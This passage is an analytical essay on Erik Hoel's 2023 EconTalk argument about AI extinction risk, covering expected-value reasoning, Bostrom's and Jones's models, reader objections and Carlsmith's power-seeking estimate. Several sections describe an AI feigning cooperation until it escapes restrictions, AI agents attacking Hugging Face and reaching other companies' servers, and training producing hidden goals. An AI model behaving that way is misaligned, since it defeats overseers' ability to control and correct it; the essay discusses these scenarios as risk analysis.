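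Roberts would have preferred inventors to restrain themselves. He said he might do something else if he thought his work could destroy the human race. But he did not expect inventors to hold back, and he recalled the story that Robert Oppenheimer told President Truman he had blood on his hands, but only after the bombs had fallen. Hoel writes in The Intrinsic Perspective that even well-meaning executives are too close to the money and the prestige to judge fairly. He relies on embarrassment rather than conscience, because companies want people to like them. As evidence, he cites the statement about its approach to safety that OpenAI published just after the Sydney reports. The statement did not mention Sydney, so he is inferring the cause from the timing. Microsoft's limits on Bing are better evidence that bad publicity works, at least when the fix is easy.

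Roberts also doubted that political systems could respond thoughtfully to such a threat, and expected them to get worse as people lost the ability to tell humans from machines. He had earlier warned that when a danger seems to justify anything, some people will want to take control. The economist Tyler Cowen shares this worry about state power in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). Hoel never answered the point about politics, because Roberts moved on to ask what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would say about all this.

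### Sam Altman's bet

Hoel began his reply by quoting Altman: "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Altman had added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Weinberger reported in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015) that Altman said this at an Airbnb conference. Altman was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and OpenAI did not yet exist. In the same interview he said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a vaguer wording that includes "sort of". Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judges that he was at least partly joking, while Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, took the remark as real concern.

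Altman's line was probably a joke about something that did worry him, since he also published a blog post that year on why people should fear machine intelligence. *I am Bing* presents the line as evidence that AI's makers had lost their optimism because of recent "breakneck progress", but it was almost eight years old. Hoel was more careful on air and said he did not know quite how Altman had meant it.

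Hoel then made the best case he could for Altman, which was that someone is going to build this technology, so a person who worries about it should get there before somebody more reckless. Hoel called this an honourable motive if it was the real one. According to Fortune (2025), Altman made much the same argument on Theo Von's podcast two years later, saying that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would.

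But Hoel suspected another motive, and compared Altman to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried took huge risks because he judged them by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Hoel thinks Altman "probably" judges AI the same way and believes that a possible glorious future outweighs the chance of disaster. A footnote in *I am Bing* adds that the stakes are higher with AI, because a mistake by Altman would kill everybody, while Bankman-Fried's cost his customers their savings.

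Bankman-Fried did reason like this. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. He was willing to play, and to keep playing, assuming that the second Earth was of no use to the first. The chance of surviving ten rounds is about 0.1%. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, recalled this answer when the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud described him as willing to flip a coin over life on Earth. Hoel quotes nothing comparable from Altman. Bankman-Fried also went to prison for taking his customers' money, not for making reckless bets with his own.

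### Why the average can mislead

Roberts agreed that expected value is a bad guide to life. He cited Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, whose rule is that you have to stay in the game. In this kind of situation, the aim is to avoid ruin, a loss you can't recover from.

A made-up bet shows why. A gambler can stake everything he has on a game that triples it with a probability of 90% and otherwise takes it all. The expected value of one round is

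0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

times his stake. That is excellent, so he plays, and for the same reason he plays again. After ten rounds his expected value is 2.7^10, or about 20,600 times the original stake, but his chance of having anything left is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

The average is so high because about a third of such gamblers would end up with 59,049 times their money, while the rest would have nothing. A gambler who bets only 85% of his money each time can never lose it all, and over many rounds his money still roughly doubles per round. This strategy doesn't work for a bet on human extinction, because nobody can keep part of humanity out of the bet.

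In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turn this into a rule for governments. If people take even a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin often enough, ruin becomes nearly certain. They also treat the harm of global ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky action.

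The first argument is sound if the risk stays the same. If instead the chance of ruin starts at 10% and halves with each round, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. The argument therefore depends on whether people will keep taking the same risk with AI or the risk will fall as they gain experience. The second argument also counts against a world without advanced AI. If any chance of extinction is infinitely bad, then so is that world, where a pandemic or a nuclear war might kill everyone, and the rule gives no way to tell which world is worse. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero and applying the principle only to a limited set of cases. They include genetically modified crops but exclude nuclear energy, which shows that the principle's results depend heavily on deciding beforehand which dangers are real.

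It is also possible to be cautious and still calculate. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economist weighs faster growth against extinction. In his simplest model, each year of running advanced AI adds *g* to people's consumption and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer. Jones uses invented figures of 10% for growth and 1% for the risk. If extra wealth loses its appeal slowly, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses its appeal faster, society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and with a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, it should not start in either case. Bankman-Fried's mistake,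 on this view, was to value a second Earth as highly as the first. Taking averages was not the problem.

The gambler's bet also leaves out the cost of not playing. A gambler who walks away keeps his money, but people who forgo AI will still fall ill and die. Hoel's answer on EconTalk was that humanity might one day cure cancer without such systems. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would make them live longer. Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about superintelligence had left Roberts a sceptic in 2014, takes this furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever

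(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

That number depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. By the same calculation, it would be right to kill 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would call monstrous. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and leaves the loss of future generations to later work. He also finds that a delay is often best if waiting makes AI safer. The delay is usually less than ten years, but longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

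*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) answers such arguments that developers should first bring the risk of extinction below something like 0.001% per century, because extinction is permanent and the benefits can wait. This reasoning holds if waiting is safe, but McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as engineered germs, which a superintelligence might reduce. A slowdown therefore makes most sense if AI is the largest of these risks and researchers use the time to make it safer.

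### Would it matter if machines replaced us?

These calculations all assume that human extinction would be a loss. People who would welcome AI as our successor disagree, because it learns from human words, music and art. Roberts objected to this view on religious grounds. He takes the idea of God seriously, and believers think human beings have a special role in the world, so for them giving way to something supposedly better cannot be a goal. This objection would hold even if the machines were conscious, kind and happy, but it will not persuade anyone who does not share the belief. A secular version is that parents can want their children to live without thinking they are the best in the world.

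Hoel's response was mostly about public reaction. He compared the successor view to worshipping "Xanon, Supreme Dark Lord of the Galaxy", which in his analogy is amusing at parties until Xanon's messengers arrive. He writes that 99.9% of Americans would have no patience for the view. He invented that figure, and it isn't evidence that the view is wrong. But his argument was political, and a movement that welcomes human extinction is unlikely to win elections.

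### The public's reaction

Hoel expected people to support regulation because they would see the harm for themselves. He wrote that unrestrained AI causes "data pollution", just as burning fuel pollutes rivers, and gave the example of a science fiction magazine that had stopped taking submissions because so many were machine-written. He told Roberts he "would not be shocked" if within five years 95% of what appeared on the internet was junk from language models.

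The five years run until March 2028. The marketing firm Graphite sampled 65,000 English-language web articles and found that machines were writing about half of new ones by late 2024, after which the share stopped rising. Another firm, Ahrefs, looked at 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some machine-written text in 74% of them, though only 2.5% seemed entirely machine-written. Both firms used AI detectors, which Hoel himself warned make mistakes. Machine-written text is not always junk. Graphite also found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Hoel was right that machine-written text would flood the web, but 95% looks too high.

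Most Americans now share Hoel's worry. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But Hoel wanted sustained outrage, and worry in a poll falls short of that. As recently as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that people had moved on from the alarm of 2023 and were using AI to plan children's birthday parties.

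Governments have acted cautiously. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union and California have passed laws that require the largest developers to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. On 29 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

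This is close to Hoel's 2023 prediction that companies would sign up to safety standards under pressure. It is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from the public and how much from the attack, though he always expected incidents to add to the pressure from activists. The slowdown he wanted has not followed. Auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises, but the measures announced in December set no limit on how intelligent its models may become.

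## How listeners, readers and later guests responded

The economist Joy Buchanan wrote an EconTalk "Extra", a short follow-up post, for Hoel's episode, titled "Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?" In a post about it on Economist Writing Every Day, she quotes Hoel's remark about building a parking lot over the wildlife next door and asks what would happen if AI agents treated people as people now treat wild deer.

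The history of white-tailed deer in the United States complicates Hoel's argument. By 1900 perhaps half a million remained. Hunters and conservationists then protected them, partly so that there would be deer to hunt. There are now about 30 million, and hunters kill around six million a year. The deer have no say in this, yet the species is flourishing. The comparison illustrates how people could lose control of their lives to something more intelligent, but it gives little support to the fear of extinction.

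### Could people just turn it off?

Readers of Hoel's newsletter argued with him at greater length in the comments on his two essays. Most wrote before the episode aired and were responding only to the essays, but at least one had already heard his interview with Roberts.

One reader complained that people underestimate humanity when they imagine a fight with a machine. The reader argued that running an AI takes so much equipment that it is "huge, loud, and stationary", and that people could cut the power or bomb the server room. The AI, in this reader's view, would have to kill billions of people on several continents while stuck inside the internet, like one clever person on the Moon trying to wipe out all the bacteria on Earth. Another reader replied that a superintelligence might see options that people cannot conceive of. The first answered that even the smartest man in the world can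 be killed with a sword.

This reader wanted three safeguards: make the AI cooperative, restrict what it can do, and keep it easy to destroy. Only one of them has to work. If each failed independently 20% of the time, all three would fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But the failures would probably be related. An uncooperative AI would have reason to behave well until it found a way around the restrictions, and nobody would destroy a data centre that seemed to be working properly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 also reached another company's servers without moving any hardware.

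The same reader argued that cooperating with people would be the quickest way for an AI to achieve almost any goal, because people build the server rooms, generate the electricity and write the text it learns from. This is a stronger objection to Hoel's case because it uses his own reasoning. Instrumental convergence gives a machine reason to protect whatever it needs, and for now it needs people. In the inequality for the box-moving machine, this dependence raises *r*, the chance that resisting people spoils the task. But *r* would fall again if machines learned to run the power stations and chip factories themselves. The reader also saw this problem, and warned against cooperating with AI so fully that it lost all its weaknesses.

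Several readers thought that a mind without a body could not become so dangerous. One argued that human reasoning relies on unconscious abilities that come from the body. Another thought intelligence needs a constant stream of sensation and some control over it, and predicted that AI would stall for centuries. A third thought instead that an AI that knows the physical and social world only approximately might be very powerful and destroy people by accident, like someone using a hammer for a job that needs a needle and thread.

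In a related comment, a reader said they would not call a system intelligent if it could not find what it needs and avoid what harms it, as a single-celled organism can. Hoel replied that insects pursue goals and try to survive, and that these traits are probably easier to produce than intelligence because they are much more common in nature. In his view, ChatGPT already had much of the harder part, intelligence.

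That inference is weak. Living things try to survive because the ones that didn't left no descendants, which is little evidence of how hard the trait is to engineer. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could play draughts like an adult long before they could see and move like a one-year-old. Hoel's conclusion has held up better than his reasoning, since AI agents in 2026 pursued goals for days without bodies. A body still matters for repairing a power station, so AI's dependence on people is the better objection.

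### Readers on what to do

Some readers shared Hoel's worry but disliked his remedy. One who worked in computer security had seen colleagues lose influence because they talked only about limiting risks. This reader thought safety advocates should work inside the companies and say "yes, and" more often than "no", with some regulation alongside, and called this a poor method but the least bad one. The reader also disputed Hoel's comparison with energy, because American cities had electricity by about 1920 but conserving it became a public concern only after the oil embargo of 1973.

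Insiders have been better at finding problems than at making a company stop. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as joint head of the OpenAI team working on how to control superintelligent systems. He said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. But the detailed accounts of the 2026 incidents exist because people inside Anthropic and OpenAI investigated them or let outsiders investigate.

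Another reader, who admired the essays, thought a pause in AI research could backfire. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion weights, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, nearly 600 times as many. If a shortage of computing power is holding AI back, the reader argued, continued research would give people practice with systems less intelligent than themselves. If research stopped for 20 years, it might jump very quickly to superhuman systems when it resumed.

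The comparison with the brain is a poor guide, since in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reached gold-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad problems with a model of fewer than 700 billion weights. The point about practice is better, because people learned a good deal from Sydney and from the Hugging Face attack, though neither system involved could have destroyed humanity.

Two readers suggested more ordinary precautions. One noted that companies have to test software thoroughly before it controls anything that could hurt people. The reader argued that AI is too complex to test this way, so regulators should keep it away from anything dangerous, however intelligent it becomes, but wondered whether "some idiot" would ignore the rule. A mistake can also give AI access it shouldn't have, as when an error in the set-up let Anthropic's models reach real companies.

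The other, a former federal regulator, agreed with Hoel that it was time to panic, because the right time to panic about something growing exponentially always looks too early. This reader recommended automatic checks at the computing clusters where companies train their models, and separation of duties, which means nobody can both make a change and approve it.

A reader with a one-year-old found the disaster scenarios unlikely, because ChatGPT failed at about a third of the simple things they asked it to do and the theory of instrumental convergence seemed to model machines too closely on human minds. But the reader was not very certain, and wanted to take very little risk that the people predicting catastrophe were right. Hoel replied that this was basically the right balance. The reader's position is also easier to defend than Hoel's, because it does not require establishing any of the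 four steps in his argument, and even someone who is 95% sure that the scenarios are wrong accepts a 5% chance that they are right.

### Yudkowsky, Cowen and Mowshowitz

Roberts kept inviting guests to argue about the subject. In EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI*, released on 8 May 2023, Yudkowsky insisted that everyone on Earth will die once AI becomes smarter than people. When Roberts asked why, Yudkowsky asked him why he didn't already believe it. One listener who mostly shared Yudkowsky's fears wrote on an internet forum that the conversation was a train wreck, because Yudkowsky kept attacking Roberts's objections instead of making his own case.

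In response to the question, Roberts said his own view was changing rapidly. Hoel's campfire story had given him pause, and he had been surprised to learn that nobody understood how the models worked. He still did not think ChatGPT itself was dangerous, and Yudkowsky agreed.

Yudkowsky's central argument is that rewarding a result does not create a mind that wants that result. Suppose trainers press a "win" button whenever a system does what they hoped. Training strengthens whatever made the system win, which could be a wish to help, a wish to have the button pressed, or something nobody has thought of. The trainers cannot tell these apart until the system has new options. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced people who enjoy sex. Once contraceptives were available, many people chose to have sex without having children. Hoel had used evolution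 to argue that a simple training task can produce dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky adds that those abilities may come with the wrong goals.

This is a good reason to doubt that training gives developers what they want, but it does not justify near-certainty. Evolution could not inspect what people wanted and correct it, as developers can at least try to do, yet most people love their children. Yudkowsky answers that developers can learn from their mistakes only until a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. In *Time* that March, he had called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

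A week later, in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. That criticism fits Yudkowsky better than Hoel, who hoped that pressure on a few companies would achieve much of what was needed. Cowen also said they needed to make a more convincing case. Climate scientists publish models whose assumptions anyone can examine, but he complained that nobody had produced one for extinction by AI in some twenty years of discussion.

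That was a little unfair. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
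4. Some of these systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The chance that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Anyone who thinks the third step is half as likely as Carlsmith estimated can halve the total, which is the kind of examination Cowen wanted. But the numbers are Carlsmith's own judgements, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Cowen was right that nobody could check forecasts of extinction the way climate scientists check their models against measured temperatures, though the lack of a good model isn't evidence that AI is safe.

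Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is worried about its dangers, responded in EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), released on 7 August. He thinks the debate about extinction is shallow because people assume that everyone must be either for technological progress or against it, as if society had a single dial. Someone who asks for limits on AI then seems to oppose new housing, nuclear power and medicines as well. Mowshowitz himself wants more of all those things and still wants limits on AI. His theory may explain why some people dismiss the danger too quickly, but it is not the model that Cowen asked for.

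### Roberts and Hoel since then

Cowen made his twentieth appearance on EconTalk on 24 February 2026. Roberts began with the "doom and gloom" about mass unemployment that he had been seeing on social media. His own worries were milder. He wondered what people would do with a lot of leisure, since work gives many of them meaning. He also wondered how quickly taxi and truck drivers might lose their jobs, though he would never choose a human driver over a driverless car. He thought the world would be much better with AI as long as the economy grew and people had a chance to improve themselves. When Cowen suggested that AI would write laws better than people could, Roberts doubted that it would govern well, because governing means making trade-offs and has no optimal answer. Cowen replied that he would vote for a chatbot over most current leaders.

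Cowen's biggest worry was that AI would make politics worse in ways that are hard to predict. He added that there are no very good models of politics, the same fault he had found in 2023 with the case that AI threatens human extinction. Both men spoke five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Roberts also announced the results of a survey of listeners' favourite episodes of 2025. A third of respondents chose a conversation with the economist Mike Munger about what capitalism is, and no episode about AI was in the top ten.

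Some of Hoel's later writing on AI concerns culture more than extinction. In *The New York Times* in March 2024 he proposed a "Clean Internet Act", modelled on the Clean Air Act, that would make companies build detectable patterns into their models' output. A year later, people used ChatGPT's new image generator to fill social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Hoel compared the effect of so much imitation to repeating a word until it loses its meaning. A machine can cause this harm without being smarter than people or having goals.

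Hoel also came to doubt that AI would advance as quickly as he had feared. In November 2024, after press reports that OpenAI's next large model was disappointing, he wrote that the models' basic intelligence had probably plateaued at GPT-4. But companies were already training models to reason at length before answering, and by July 2025 such models were solving Olympiad problems at a gold-medal level.

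Hoel has become more definite that language models are not conscious. In 2023 a reader asked how he could call them "probably not conscious" if, as he and Kleiner had argued, behaviour cannot settle the question. He answered that their argument applied to theories that match physical states to experiences, and that a correct matching might exist even if nobody could find it. In December 2025 he published the paper *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, which assumes that any acceptable theory of consciousness must be testable and non-trivial.

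The weights of today's models normally stay fixed while people use them, so in principle a gigantic lookup table could replace a model and give the same output for every input. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table isn't, it distinguishes between two systems that behave identically, even though behaviour is the only available evidence. If it implies that both are conscious because they behave alike, no test could refute it, because it can never conflict with their behaviour. Hoel concludes that no acceptable theory could imply that the model is conscious. He thinks the argument doesn't apply to human brains because they never stop learning, so a fixed table would soon stop matching them.

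This counts more clearly against a certain kind of theory than against consciousness itself. Hoel told his reader that the correct matching might exist without anyone being able to find it. If so, a language model could be conscious even though no testable theory implies that it is. The argument also would not cover a future model that kept learning as people used it. If Hoel is right about present models, he has a better answer to people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, because machines built like today's would feel nothing.
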